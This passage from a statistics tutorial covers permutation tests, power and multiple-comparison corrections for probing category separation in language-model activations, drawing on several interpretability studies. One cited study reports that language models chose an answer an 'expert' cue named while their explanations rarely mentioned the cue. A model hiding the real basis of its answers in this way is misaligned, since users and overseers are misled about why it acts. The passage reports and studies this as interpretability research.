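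In the example with the outlier coordinate, the formula gives 41% power at 4,000 questions per class, but the actual power is about 18% because the distribution is skewed. The gap narrows at high power, where reaching 80% takes about 7,500 questions instead of the formula's 7,000. The permutation test still keeps the false positive rate to 5%.

Chen and Qin's condition for a normal distribution is that tr(Σ⁴) is much smaller than tr(Σ²)². A researcher can check this by computing the ratio of the first to the second, which lies between 0 and 1. The ratio is 0.0002 in the even example and 0.99 in the example with the outlier.

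*Two Sample Testing in High Dimension via Maximum Mean Discrepancy* (Gao and Shao, 2021) finds that the normal approximation for a related family of statistics can improve as the dimension grows. This fits the example with noise spread evenly across coordinates. In the other example, adding thousands of coordinates doesn't improve the approximation as long as one coordinate dominates the noise.

For skewed cases there is a cruder guarantee that needs no normal distribution. Kim, Balakrishnan and Wasserman (2020), in *Minimax optimality of permutation tests*, derive a condition for power from only the average and the variance of a statistic, before and after shuffling. Take a statistic whose shuffled values average zero, such as the noise-corrected squared separation described below. At the 0.05 level with 80% power, its true average has to be at least

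3.2 × its standard deviation + 14.1 × the standard deviation after shuffling.

When the two standard deviations are about equal, the total is 17.3 standard deviations, compared with 2.49 under the normal approximation. The guaranteed sample size is therefore about seven times the formula's. Few researchers would plan for that many inputs, but the guarantee limits how far wrong the formula can be.

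Their paper also shows that permutation tests can be rate-optimal, meaning that no other test can reliably detect separations smaller by more than a constant factor. In a case close to ours, each observation is a single item from a list, such as one word from a vocabulary, so the centroid of a class is its table of frequencies. The smallest separation their test can detect then shrinks with sample size as in the formula above, with the sum of the squared frequencies in place of tr(Σ²).

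### Scaling and whitening

Dividing every coordinate by its standard deviation removes the outlier's influence. The effect on the required sample depends on where the separation lies:

| A separation of one standard deviation along | Questions per class, unscaled | Questions per class, scaled |
|---|---|---|
| an ordinary coordinate | 7,500 | 450 |
| the outlier coordinate | 16 | 450 |

Scaling can go wrong if the category information is concentrated in the outlier coordinate. It can also go wrong when some coordinates barely vary, because it inflates their small fluctuations until those coordinates count as much as any other. As noted earlier, it helps less with directions that combine many coordinates.

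Whitening goes further by rotating and rescaling the activations so that every direction has variance 1 and no two directions are correlated. This requires the inverse of the covariance matrix, which Chen and Qin explain is a problem in high dimensions. When the number of dimensions is comparable to the number of observations, the largest and smallest variances in the estimated covariance matrix don't approach the true ones, even in large samples. Dividing by badly underestimated variances adds noise.

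A researcher could instead estimate the covariance from a large body of unlabeled text, since whitening doesn't need the category labels. This solves the estimation problem if the text resembles the test inputs, but whitening can still reduce power when the separation lies in a high-variance direction. Suppose 50 directions have a variance of 1, the other 4,046 have almost none, and the separation lies in one of the 50 with |δ|² = 0.5. Without whitening, the test needs about 100 inputs per class. With whitening, it needs about 900, because each of the 4,046 low-variance directions now contributes as much noise as each of the 50.

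Wei and colleagues mention a different approach, by Lopes and colleagues, which projects the data onto a random subspace small enough that the covariance matrix can be inverted, as the classical test requires. But a random subspace of 50 dimensions out of 4,096 keeps on average only about 1% of |δ|². Keeping the 50 directions with the most variance, chosen without the labels, usually works better if there is reason to expect the categories to differ along them.

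### Unequal classes and matched pairs

With n_A inputs in one class and n_B in the other, the noise in the centroid difference has covariance Σ(1/n_A + 1/n_B). The formulas still apply if n is

n = 2 n_A n_B / (n_A + n_B),

the harmonic mean of the class sizes. Classes of 8 and 24 are equivalent to two classes of 12, so 32 inputs do the work of 24. The condition that Kim, Balakrishnan and Wasserman derive for two-sample tests contains the same factor, 1/n_A + 1/n_B.

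The harmonic mean of the two class sizes never exceeds twice the smaller one, so 50 medical questions and any number of legal ones are equivalent to at most 100 per class. Extra inputs in the larger class still increase power. Classes of 50 and 150 are equivalent to 75 each, so balancing them by discarding 100 inputs, the previous section's remedy for unequal scatter, lowers n from 75 to 50.

When the classes' covariances differ, Chen and Qin's power formula averages them, weighting each class's covariance by the other class's share of the data. The smaller class's covariance therefore gets more weight, and adding inputs raises power most in a class that is both small and widely scattered.

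Matched pairs can save many inputs. When each template yields one medical and one legal question, only the variation of the difference within pairs matters. Writing Σ_d for the covariance of those differences, the number of pairs needed is

n ≈ 3.5 · √tr(Σ_d²) / |δ|².

If the two questions in a pair are unrelated, Σ_d is 2Σ and the formula gives 7.0, as before. If they correlate at 0.5 in every direction, Σ_d equals Σ and half as many pairs are enough.

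### More than two classes

With k classes of n inputs each, the test uses pseudo-F or the between-class sum of squares. Let S be the sum of the squared distances from the k true centroids to their average. Then

n ≈ 3.5 · √(k − 1) · √tr(Σ²) / S per class.

For two classes S is |δ|²/2, which again gives 7.0.

The effect of extra classes on power depends on how the centroids are arranged. With ten classes in the even 4,096-dimensional space, if every pair of centroids is 1 unit apart, S is 4.5 and the test needs about 150 inputs per class, a third of the number for two classes. If nine classes share a centroid and only the tenth lies 1 unit away, S is 0.9 and the test needs about 750 per class.

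In the second arrangement, a researcher who suspected the tenth class beforehand could test it against the other nine pooled together. Classes of n and 9n are equivalent to two classes of 1.8n, so about 250 inputs per class would be enough. Picking the tenth class after looking at the centroids doesn't give the same reduction in sample size, because the test would then have to account for the nine other classes the researcher could have picked.

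### Estimating the separation without the noise

The observed distance D overestimates the true separation, often by a large factor. In the even example with 50 questions per class, it averages 12.8 whether the true separation is 0 or 1. Researchers who compare raw centroid distances between layers, or between datasets of different sizes, may mostly be comparing noise.

Subtracting the expected noise corrects this:

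corrected squared separation = D² − s_A²/n_A − s_B²/n_B,

where s_A² and s_B² are the total variances within the classes, defined as for the Welch-type statistic. Chen and Qin trace the idea to a 1996 paper by Bai and Saranadasa, who subtract a noise term based on the pooled covariance of the two classes. With equal class sizes, the pooled and separate versions give the same number.

For the eight activations from the section on the test's steps, D² is 9, s_A² is 10/3 and s_B² is 14/3. The corrected value is 9 − 0.83 − 1.17 = 7, so the estimated separation is √7 ≈ 2.6 instead of 3. If the two classes are the same size, a reader can make the same correction using D² and a published pseudo-F, because noise makes up a share 1/F of D². Here F is 4.5, so the corrected value is 9 × (1 − 1/4.5) = 7.

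The cross-validated product avoids the noise term in another way. The researcher splits each class at random into two halves and computes the centroid difference in each half, giving D₁ and D₂. Both have the same average, δ, and their noise is independent, so the average of their dot product D₁·D₂ is exactly |δ|². When there is no true separation, the product from a single split has a standard deviation √2 times that of the subtraction estimate. Averaging over all possible splits removes this extra variability and leads to the statistic that Chen and Qin propose, which uses only the dot products between different inputs.

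The two estimates are then identical if the inputs are independent. If the inputs come in groups, such as several questions from one template, the usual s²/n is smaller than the actual noise, so subtracting it leaves some noise in the estimate. The cross-validated product still works as long as all the questions from a template go into the same half.

Either estimate can be negative when the true separation is small. With 50 questions per class in the even example, the corrected squared separation averages 1 but has a standard deviation of about 3.6, so it is negative in roughly 40% of studies. Averages over layers or datasets should include these negative values, because replacing them with zero brings back an upward bias.

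With equal classes, the correction doesn't change the p-value, because the corrected value rises whenever D² does.

### Planning from a pilot study

The sample-size formula requires |δ|² and tr(Σ²), but a small pilot study can supply only tr(Σ²). With 20 questions per class in the even example, the raw centroid distance would be about 20 units instead of 1, and using it in the formula would suggest that one question per class is enough. The corrected squared separation would average 1, but its standard deviation would be 9.

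Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) ran into a similar problem in *On the data requirements of probing*, when they asked how many examples a researcher needs to tell which of two probing set-ups is more accurate. They halved the difference in accuracy from a pilot study and used a generalization bound to find a training set large enough to guarantee that margin. Such a bound limits how far a trained classifier is likely to fall short of the best possible one. They then estimated power by simulation, repeatedly drawing test examples and counting how often a test of the difference was significant.

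One comparison tested BERT against GloVe, an older method that gives each word a fixed vector, on telling past from present tense. In the simulations, 16,384 training and 4,096 test examples were enough for a power of 0.8. The method's recommended training set ranged from 158,000 to 4.6 million examples, depending on the size of the pilot. The range is this wide because the accuracy difference measured in the pilots varied from 0.009 to 0.049, and the recommended size is inversely proportional to the square of that difference. A 5.4-fold variation in the difference therefore produces a 29-fold variation in the recommended size.

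The bound in that method also uses the wrong count of possible probes. A probe with D + 1 32-bit weights has (2³²)^(D+1) possible forms, but the calculation uses 2³² × (D + 1). For D = 4,096 and a margin of 0.05, the paper gives 40,000 training examples, while the correct count would give about 73 million. The simulations are therefore better evidence than the bound for how many examples are needed.

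The researcher should therefore set |δ| to the smallest separation that would matter, chosen independently of the pilot. For example, it could be all or a fraction of the noise-corrected separation for a category that the model clearly represents, such as the language of the text.

Estimating tr(Σ²) takes some care too. The obvious method, squaring the sample covariance matrix and taking its trace, gives far too large a value in high dimensions. With 20 questions per class in the even example, it would put the effective dimension at about 38 instead of 4,096, and the formula would then ask for 4,700 questions per class instead of 450. Chen and Qin correct for this with products of different observations, each measured from an average that leaves both of them out. A simpler estimate along the same lines takes four different inputs x₁, x₂, x₃ and x₄ from one class and computes

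[(x₁ − x₂)·(x₃ − x₄)]² / 4.

Its average is exactly tr(Σ²), so the researcher can draw many sets of four and take the mean.

### Simulating the whole test

The formulas don't cover blocks, scaling, skewed noise or most other statistics. A simulation can handle all of these by running the planned test on artificial studies:

1. Collect activations from inputs like those in the planned study, with one vector per independent unit. Subtract each class's centroid from its members, so that only the scatter remains.
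2. Choose a separation: a length |δ| and a direction.
3. Draw n vectors for each class from this pool and add δ to those in one class.
4. Run the complete permutation test, including any scaling or retraining, and record whether p is at most 0.05.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 about 1,000 times. The share of significant results estimates the power, with a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points when the power is near 80%.
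6. Increase n until the power is high enough.

Running the simulation with δ = 0 helps check the code, since about 5% of the results should then be significant. It also helps to try several directions, because power can differ greatly between a direction in which the activations vary a lot and one in which they vary little.

The pool of activations used in the simulation has to be large compared with the effective dimension. Vectors from 20 questions per class span at most 38 dimensions after centering, so every artificial study drawn from them has an effective dimension of 38 or less, whatever the true value. The simulation therefore understates the power, for the same reason that the obvious estimate of tr(Σ²) overstates the noise. If the true effective dimension is 50, even a pool of 100 questions per class leads to a sample about 12% larger than necessary. Activations from a few thousand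 unlabeled questions on similar subjects make a better pool and usually take little compute to record.

A thousand artificial studies with 999 shuffles each require about a million evaluations of the statistic. Gao and Shao estimate that a permutation test takes N²pB operations, for N inputs, p dimensions and B shuffles. For a centroid test, computing the dot products between inputs only once reduces this to about N²p + N²B. The researcher can also narrow down the sample sizes first by comparing the noise-corrected separation with a normal threshold, then run the full test only for the few values of n that look promising. When there is a dominant direction, though, this shortcut has the same error as the formula.

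## What a significant result shows, and what it does not

Suppose the permutation test on medical and legal questions gives p = 0.003 at layer 21. This result alone does not show that the network represents the topic of a question. The researcher may have tested many layers and reported the one with the lowest p-value. The activations may differ only because the questions contain different words, which would separate them even in an untrained network. The difference may also be tiny, or the network may not use it.

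### The best of many layers

A researcher who tests each of 63 layers at the 0.05 level has a 1 − 0.95⁶³ = 96% chance of at least one false positive if the labels carry no information and the layers give independent results. Neighbouring layers of a transformer tend to give similar results, so the true chance is lower, by an amount that depends on the activations. Trying several distance measures or token positions raises the chance again.

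Bollepally, Muralee and colleagues (2026) trained a probe at every layer of two small models to distinguish 20 conventional sentences from 20 idiomatic ones. They report permutation tests only for the layers where accuracy peaked, and only as p < 0.05. That threshold is too lenient for a layer chosen as the best of 17 or more, and readers can't correct for the choice without the exact p-values. The accuracies are still reassuring, because even the lower of the two peaks was 85% (34 of 40 sentences), which guessing would reach about four times in a million.

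### The maximum-statistic correction

A permutation test can account for the search by repeating it after every shuffle:

1. Compute the statistic at all 63 layers with the real labels and keep the largest value.
2. Shuffle the labels once and use the same shuffled labels at every layer.
3. Recompute the statistic at all 63 layers and again keep only the largest value, whichever layer it comes from.
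4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 B times. If b of the shuffled maxima are at least as large as the real one, p = (1 + b) / (B + 1).

The largest value over all layers is a statistic computed from activations and labels, so the earlier proof about false positives applies to it. Using the same shuffle for every layer keeps the layers as strongly correlated in the shuffled data as in the real data. Shuffling the labels separately for each layer would treat the layers as independent, which usually makes the maxima too large and reduces power.

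To get a corrected p-value for each of the other layers, the researcher counts how many of the same maxima are at least as large as that layer's statistic.

If the researcher picked the best of eight distance measures as well as the best layer, they have to search all 504 combinations of measure and layer again for each shuffle. Alternatively, they can choose the layer with one set of questions and test only that layer with another set. This needs no correction for the search but leaves fewer questions for the test.

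The statistic should be comparable between layers. Raw centroid distances usually aren't, because activation vectors tend to grow longer with depth, so most of the maxima would come from late layers. Pseudo-F avoids that problem, but it varies more by chance in layers where the effective dimension is low. The researcher can make the layers comparable by converting every value, real or shuffled, into a p-value based on its rank among the values for the same layer, then using the smallest p-value over all layers in place of the largest statistic.

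### Bonferroni and false-discovery control

Two common alternatives are the Bonferroni correction and the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so a layer is significant only if its p-value is at most 0.05/63 ≈ 0.00079. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure finds the largest i for which the i-th smallest p-value is at most 0.05 × i/63, and counts that p-value and all smaller ones as significant.

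| Correction | What it limits to 5% | Fewest shuffles for 63 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum statistic | Chance of any false positive | 19 |
| Bonferroni | Chance of any false positive | 1,259 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | Expected share of false positives among the significant results | 19 if all layers are significant, 1,259 if only one is |

These are bare minimums, and a real study should use many more shuffles.

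The Bonferroni correction works however the layers are correlated, but it always divides the significance threshold by 63. If neighbouring layers are so similar that the 63 behave like ten independent ones, a threshold of about 0.005 would be enough. The maximum-statistic correction uses the data to set a threshold that accounts for this similarity.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is useful for finding the layers where two classes differ. If 30 of 63 layers have p-values of 0.02 or less, all 30 count as significant, because 0.05 × 30/63 is 0.024. When the tests are independent or positively dependent, the procedure keeps the share of false positives among significant layers at or below 5%, but only on average over many studies. If layers are correlated, false positives tend to occur together. Most studies of meaningless labels produce none, while a few produce a long run of them. A run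 of significant neighbouring layers is therefore not much better evidence than a single significant layer.

### Testing 32,000 features at once

*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) used a null distribution of maxima for a much larger search. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few directions, called features, chosen from many thousands. The study applied one with about 32,000 features to layer 20 of Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct, a small language model.

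One study used about 100 answers to each of 40 prompts. Half the prompts invited introspection ("what fascinates you?") and half were practical, such as requests for recipes. For each feature, the researchers subtracted its average activation in the practical answers from its average in the introspective answers that used words like "consciousness". The largest difference for any feature was 31.55. They then shuffled the answers between the two groups 200 times and recorded the largest difference each time. These maxima averaged 1.43 and none reached 31.55, so p = 1/201.

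The feature studied most closely had a difference of 11.87, which was not the largest. The test is still valid, because each maximum can come from any feature. The 11.87 is also far above the null maxima, about 95% of which lay between 0.60 and 3.34.

Standardising the differences would have ruined the test's power. The standardised score divides each difference by the standard deviation of the differences across all features. Shuffling the labels makes nearly all the differences small, so the divisor shrinks too, and the largest score was higher with shuffled labels than with real ones.

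One flaw is that the test shuffled answers individually, even though about 100 answers share each prompt. If half the variance in a feature lies between prompts, the true chance differences are about √(1 + 99 × 0.5) ≈ 7 times as large as those the shuffles produced. The null maxima would then average about 10 and mostly stay below 24, so the result would probably still be significant.

### The depression-symptom study

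Zhu and colleagues wanted to measure symptoms of depression from a model's activations instead of its answers. Their 51 texts came from two diagnostic manuals, three rating scales and PROCEED, a list of outcomes that patients said mattered to them. Of these, 19 covered mood, 24 covered bodily symptoms and 8 covered suicidality.

In a pilot, Gemma-3-27B-PT's activations on the PROCEED texts separated from those on all the others, regardless of symptom, because the PROCEED texts were bullet-point lists. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4 rewrite every text as third-person prose, and they reviewed the rewrites.

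Rewriting the texts did not remove every difference between those on mood and those on bodily symptoms. The three PROCEED texts on mood are each about 100 words or longer, while the four on bodily symptoms are 16 to 23 words long. One rating scale supplied 11 of the 24 bodily texts but only 4 of the 19 on mood. Shuffling the labels within each source would have controlled for source but not for length, and would still have allowed about 2.6 × 10¹⁵ possible labelings.

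In the main analysis, Zhu and colleagues ran PERMANOVA and PERMDISP (the test for unequal scatter) with 9,999 shuffles on each of the 504 combinations of 63 layers and eight distance measures. They excluded combinations with a significant PERMDISP result and chose layer 21, which had the largest remaining pseudo-F (6.91, p = 0.0002, with Euclidean distance). R² was about 0.22, compared with 0.04 expected by chance.

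The study corrects for nine comparisons in a later analysis but reports no correction for these 504 tests. Multiplying the p-value of 0.0002 by the 63 layers gives 0.013, which is still significant, but multiplying it by all 504 tests gives 0.10. No result in the search could have passed a Bonferroni correction for all 504 tests, because the smallest possible p-value with 9,999 shuffles is 0.0001, just above the threshold of 0.05/504 = 0.000099.

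Bonferroni is far too strict because the 504 tests reuse the same 51 texts and neighbouring layers are similar. A maximum-statistic correction would apply each shuffle to all 504 combinations and keep the smallest p-value. This correction would probably still give a significant result, because for four of the eight distance measures, no shuffle reached the observed pseudo-F at the chosen layer. It could skip the PERMDISP filter after each shuffle, since searching more combinations than the researchers chose from only makes the test stricter.

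The evidence that the groups separate *most* at layer 21 is weaker. The Euclidean pseudo-F there was 6.91, and one shuffle reached it, whereas no shuffle reached the pseudo-F of only 2.83 obtained with earth mover's distance. Chance would almost never produce a Euclidean value near 6.91 if the scatter were spread over many directions. A rough calculation that assumes normally distributed noise suggests that one or two directions hold most of the variance at layer 21. A large pseudo-F is then more likely to arise by chance, so choosing the layer with the largest value favours layers like this one. When Zhu and colleagues scaled all vectors to the same length, the Euclidean peak moved to layer 35 and fell to 3.66.

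Filtering by PERMDISP assumes that a non-significant result means the groups scatter equally, but a test with only eight texts in the smallest group could easily miss a real difference. At layer 21, the PERMDISP p-values were well above the threshold, between 0.43 and 0.65. But with energy distance on scaled vectors, the chosen layer passed with a p-value of only 0.057. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that unequal scatter explains part of the separation at the later peaks.

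They also checked layer 21 on 423 new passages, 141 per group, from a memoir, a handbook and Reddit posts. They approximated each passage's vector as a weighted sum of the three group centroids. The table shows the median weights.

| Passages about | Weight on mood centroid | Weight on bodily centroid | Weight on suicidality centroid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mood | −0.08 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| Bodily symptoms | −0.64 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
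| Suicidality | −0.74 | 0.34 | 1.40 |

In each column, the matching group has the highest median. The search over layers can't have produced this ordering, because the layer was chosen and the centroids were computed on other texts. But in each row, the largest weight is on suicidality, even for passages about mood or sleep. The weights can therefore help rank passages on one symptom, but they don't show which symptom a passage describes. The three centroids are almost parallel, so a small difference in style between clinical texts and memoirs can shift the weights a lot.

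All the mood passages come from the two books, while 88 of the bodily passages and 106 of the suicidality passages come from Reddit. The gap between mood and the other groups may therefore partly reflect differences between books and Reddit. Source is less likely to explain the gap between bodily symptoms and suicidality, since most passages in both groups come from Reddit.

### Untrained networks also separate categories

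All eight of the original suicidality texts contain "suicide", "suicidal", "dead" or "death", and none of the other 43 do. Any process that turns different words into different vectors could separate the two groups, including a network with random weights.

Suppose every word has a random vector of length L, and a text's vector is the average over its words. If word w makes up a share a_w of the words in one class and b_w in the other, the squared distance between the true centroids is roughly

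L² · Σ_w (a_w − b_w)²,

because random vectors in thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular. This is above zero whenever the classes use words at different rates. The layers of an untrained transformer scramble the vectors further, but they don't generally erase the difference. With enough texts, a permutation test will detect it, and the result will not be a false positive. The activations really do differ between the classes, but no learning was necessary to produce the difference.

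Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues demonstrated the problem in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), using a BERT model with random weights. They fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and averaged the vectors over tokens. Several of the main directions of variation correlated significantly with whether a review was positive, and a simple probe predicted this better than chance. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and found "significant" brain activity without correcting for the number of brain regions tested. Testing many directions may also explain some of the correlations in random BERT, but it doesn't explain the probe's accuracy.

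The remedy that Méloux and colleagues propose is to compute the same statistic on many randomised versions of the network. The p-value has the same formula as before, with randomised networks in place of shuffled labels. They tried it with 20 random versions of BERT:

- For sentiment, probes on every layer of the trained network clearly beat guessing, but none differed significantly from probes on the random networks.
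- For parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only the middle layers were still significant, and the advantage was much smaller than it had been over guessing.

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21 = 0.048, so the result is not significant if even one random network matches the trained one. The sentiment probes improved relative to the random networks in later layers, so using more random networks might have changed the result there.

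### Shuffled labels and random networks

Shuffling the labels and randomising the weights test different null hypotheses:

| What the researcher randomises | What stays the same | What a significant result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Trained network and inputs | The activations differ between the classes |
| All the weights | Architecture, inputs and labels | The trained network separates the classes more than random ones do |
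| All the weights except the word vectors | Architecture, trained word vectors, inputs and labels | The trained layers separate the classes more than random layers on the same word vectors do |

Méloux and colleagues used the third comparison to test whether a small model represents where places are on a map. The trained word vectors alone already held some geographical information. By the final layers, the trained model significantly outperformed networks with the same word vectors but random layers.

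Rotating the activations at random, another proposed way to build a null model, can't work for a centroid test because a rotation leaves all distances unchanged. Every rotated copy would have the same pseudo-F as the original, so p would always be 1.

A researcher needs both label shuffling and random networks. Label shuffling shows whether the difference is likely to hold for other inputs of the same kind, which the random-network comparison can't show because it uses one fixed set of inputs. Training can also change pseudo-F for reasons unrelated to the category, for instance by concentrating the variance in fewer directions. To allow for this, the researcher can express each network's pseudo-F relative to the values it gives when the labels are shuffled, then compare the networks.

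A trained network that does no better than random networks may still carry information about the category that was already in the words. A better test for learned structure is to make the wording uninformative, for example by using the same words in both classes, or to check whether a direction found with one set of wordings also separates texts that are worded quite differently. The new passages in the depression study are a partial check of this kind, but Zhu and colleagues do not report an untrained baseline.

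### Tiny p-values for small separations

With enough inputs, almost any true separation becomes significant. In the space with 4,096 independent coordinates, the sample-size formula gives about 45,000 questions per class for 80% power to detect a separation of 0.1 standard deviations. A researcher could generate that many automatically, but at that separation even the best possible classifier would guess the topic correctly only 52% of the time.

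In the depression study, Zhu and colleagues scored the 423 depressive passages and 423 descriptions of happy moments along a single "depression" direction. The difference between the two groups had a p-value of 2.5 × 10⁻⁴⁸, but a random depressive passage outscored a random happy one only 79% of the time (chance is 50%). If the scores were normally distributed with equal spread, the best cut-off would classify about 70% of the texts correctly. The happy text with the highest depression score was "Their sore throat cleared up". Zhu and colleagues conclude that the score can't reliably classify single texts.

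A researcher should therefore report an effect size with the p-value. R² needs a correction for chance, and one common version is

corrected R² = 1 − (1 − R²)(N − 1)/(N − k).

For the depression study, this correction lowers R² from 0.22 to 0.19. The corrected value is probably still too high, because the researchers chose the layer for its large pseudo-F. Measuring R² at layer 21 on the new passages would avoid that bias.

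A low R² can also mislead. Suppose two equal classes lie 6 standard deviations apart along one of the 4,096 coordinates. The separation accounts for only 0.2% of the total variance, but a classifier that uses that coordinate is 99.9% accurate. Accuracy on new inputs, or the overlap of the two classes along the best direction, measures how readable the category is, so it makes sense to report one of these alongside R².

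Centroid distance and probe accuracy can change in opposite directions. Bollepally and colleagues found that the distance between conventional and idiomatic centroids in Gemma-3-1B-PT rose with depth until a late drop, while probe accuracy declined. They suggest that the deep layers may still encode the category in a form that a linear probe can't detect. Alternatively, the noise in the distance may have grown with depth, which they could check by shuffling the labels at each layer.

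### Does the network use the category?

Activations at one layer can differ between categories without that difference affecting later layers. To find out whether the network uses the difference, a researcher has to change the activations and see whether the output changes as predicted.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen did this by adding a feature's direction to the activations while Qwen wrote its answers. One feature was most active when the model denied having thoughts or feelings. If the feature stood for such disclaimers, adding its direction should make them more common. Without any change to the activations, 88% of answers to questions such as "Are you sentient?" contained a disclaimer. This fell to 34% when they added 500 units of the direction, to 0% when they added 1,000, and to 3% when they subtracted 1,000. With 500 units added, a contemplative, philosophical style often replaced the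 disclaimer, although most of those answers also became repetitive. The feature therefore affects the answers, but not in the way its label suggests.

Experiments that alter activations also need a null distribution, because almost any large enough change disturbs the output. Subtracting three features at once filled 7 of 72 answers with meaningless placeholder codes. Random directions that distorted the activations about equally had this effect in only 6 of 2,400 answers.

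A random direction may still be too weak a baseline. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) gave language models multiple-choice questions with a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong answer. This cue made three models choose that answer 64 to 68 percentage points more often, but their explanations rarely mentioned it. Eftekharizadeh wanted to know whether the computation that produces the explanation still uses the cue.

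In Llama-3.2-3B, the option the cue had named could be identified almost perfectly from the activations. Fitted directions accounted for 95% of the variance in how new activation vectors changed when the cue named a different option. Eftekharizadeh then erased the part of the vector along the cue direction and measured how the model's first-word probabilities for the explanation changed. On a scale where actually changing the cue counts as 1, the effect was clearly above zero but very small, at 0.0028 (95% confidence interval 0.0022 to 0.0035).

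Eftekharizadeh compared the effect with two kinds of null direction:

- **Covariance-matched:** a random direction drawn so that it varies like the activations themselves. The cue direction had a significantly larger effect than this.
- **Shuffled-label:** a direction fitted by the same procedure after scrambling which option each cue named. This reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect, with edits of similar size.

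Eftekharizadeh had required in advance that a null direction reproduce clearly less than half of the effect, and the result did not meet this requirement. The shuffled-label direction probably does so well because it comes from the same real differences between activations, so it can capture whatever changes when the cue changes without identifying the option. A researcher who had used only the covariance-matched direction would have concluded that the explanation depends on the cue's content. The shuffled-label comparison is also imperfect, because shuffling the labels changes which pairs of options occur in the data.

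The explanation may still depend on the cue despite the failed test, because Eftekharizadeh edited only one direction at one token and one layer. The cue's words stayed in the prompt, where they could still affect later computations.

The size of the edit also needs checking. In Llama-3.2-1B, one type of edit passed the test, but it changed the activations about three times as much along the cue direction as along the shuffled-label direction. That difference alone might explain the larger effect.

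Readability was also a poor predictor of influence in the two Llama models. The cue was about equally readable in both, with an R² of 0.94 in the smaller model and 0.95 in the larger one, but it changed 30% of the smaller model's answers and 64% of the larger one's.

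## What a non-significant result shows: absence, too few samples, or the wrong statistic

Suppose the permutation test on medical and legal questions gives p = 0.4. The three explanations from the background section are no difference, too few questions, and a difference that leaves the centroids in place. In the even space of 4,096 independent coordinates, with 50 questions per class, a test at the 0.05 level gives a non-significant result

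- 95% of the time if the classes do not differ,
- 91% of the time if the true centroids are 1 unit apart, and
- about 95% of the time if the centroids coincide but one class scatters more widely.

A non-significant result from a small sample hardly favours any of the three explanations. The exact p-value doesn't help much either, because a value near 0.4 is about as likely with a separation of 1 as with none. With 450 questions per class, that value would be about twelve times less likely with a separation of 1 than with none. The same p-value can therefore be strong evidence against a separation of that size or no evidence at all, depending on the design. It isn't evidence against a difference in scatter in either case.

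### Choosing the smallest separation that matters

No finite study can show that a separation is exactly zero, so the researcher has to decide how small a separation would be negligible. In an example from Lenth (2001), *Guidelines for effective sample size determination*, researchers want 80% power to detect a 15 mm Hg drop in blood pressure, with an expected standard deviation of 20. They choose the 15 based on the goals of the experiment, and it is in units that a doctor can judge.

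Distances in activation space have no such familiar meaning, but the researcher can translate them into accuracy. In the even space, the best possible classifier for two equally common classes is right 60% of the time at a separation of 0.5, 69% at 1 and 84% at 2. A researcher who only cares about topics that a classifier could identify more than 69% of the time would set the threshold at 1. In real activations, the accuracy at a given distance depends on the direction, so it may be easier to defend a threshold set as a fraction of the separation for a clearly represented category, such as a tenth of the distance between English and French questions.

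The researcher should choose the threshold before seeing the result. Otherwise it is easy to pick one that the data happen to satisfy.

### The minimum detectable separation

Solving the sample-size formula for the separation gives the smallest one that n questions per class can detect with 80% power:

minimum detectable separation ≈ √( 7.0 · √tr(Σ²) / n ).

In the even space, the smallest separation the test can reliably detect is 3.0 units with 50 questions per class, 1.5 with 200 and 1.0 with 450. If the smallest separation that matters is 1 unit, a researcher with 50 questions per class knows before running the test that it will probably miss a separation of that size.

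A non-significant result does not show that the true separation is below the minimum detectable one. Hoenig and Heisey (2001) demonstrate this in *The Abuse of Power* with a sample mean of 2 and a standard error of 1.0255, which falls just short of significance in a two-sided test. The test would have had 97.4% power if the true mean were 4, but the data don't rule out 4, because the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.01 to 4.01. The power calculation does not use the observed mean, which was 2 rather than 0.

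The post *“The Abuse of Power” by J. M. Hoenig and D. M. Heisey* (2024) defends the detectable effect as a decent rule of thumb for the uncertainty of a non-significant result, but agrees that a confidence interval describes that uncertainty better. The minimum detectable separation is most useful for spotting designs that were too small from the start.

### An upper bound on the true separation

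In equivalence testing, the null hypothesis is that the separation is at least as large as the threshold Δ, so the researcher needs evidence to conclude that it is smaller. Hoenig and Heisey describe Schuirmann's method for effects that can be positive or negative. If the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −Δ and Δ, the effect is negligible at the 0.05 level. A distance can't be negative, so only the upper end of the interval, which is a 95% upper bound, has to be below Δ.

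Let U be the noise-corrected squared separation and v the within-class variance along the direction in which the centroids differ. An approximate 95% upper bound on the true squared separation is the number u that satisfies

u = U + 1.645 · √( 8 tr(Σ²)/n² + 8uv/n ).

The researcher can find u by trying a value on the right-hand side, computing the left, and repeating until the two agree. If v is unknown, the largest variance in any direction gives a cautious bound. Every row below has a p-value of 0.40.

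| Questions per class | Minimum detectable separation | Corrected squared separation | Upper bound on the separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.0 | 0.92 | 2.7 |
| 200 | 1.5 | 0.23 | 1.3 |
| 450 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.89 |
| 1,800 | 0.5 | 0.025 | 0.44 |

With a threshold of 1, the separation is negligible in the last two rows and undecided in the first two. If the true separation is zero, about 470 questions per class give an 80% chance of showing that it is below 1. Detecting a separation of 1 takes a similar number, 450, so a sample large enough to detect a difference of a given size is usually also large enough to rule it out when the true difference is zero. If the true separation is just under 1, showing that it is below 1 takes far more questions.

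A separation can be both significant and negligible. For example, with 5,000 questions per class, a corrected squared separation of 0.09 gives p = 0.006 and an upper bound of 0.39. An older rule calls a separation negligible only if the test has high power and the result is non-significant. Hoenig and Heisey point out that, under this rule, the observed difference must be closer to zero to count as negligible as the study becomes more precise. More data should instead make it easier to show that a small difference is small.

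Claiming that the separation is negligible at every layer requires the upper bound to be below the threshold at each layer. This claim needs no correction for the number of layers, but a researcher who reports only the layer with the lowest bound does need one.

### Why power at the observed effect adds nothing

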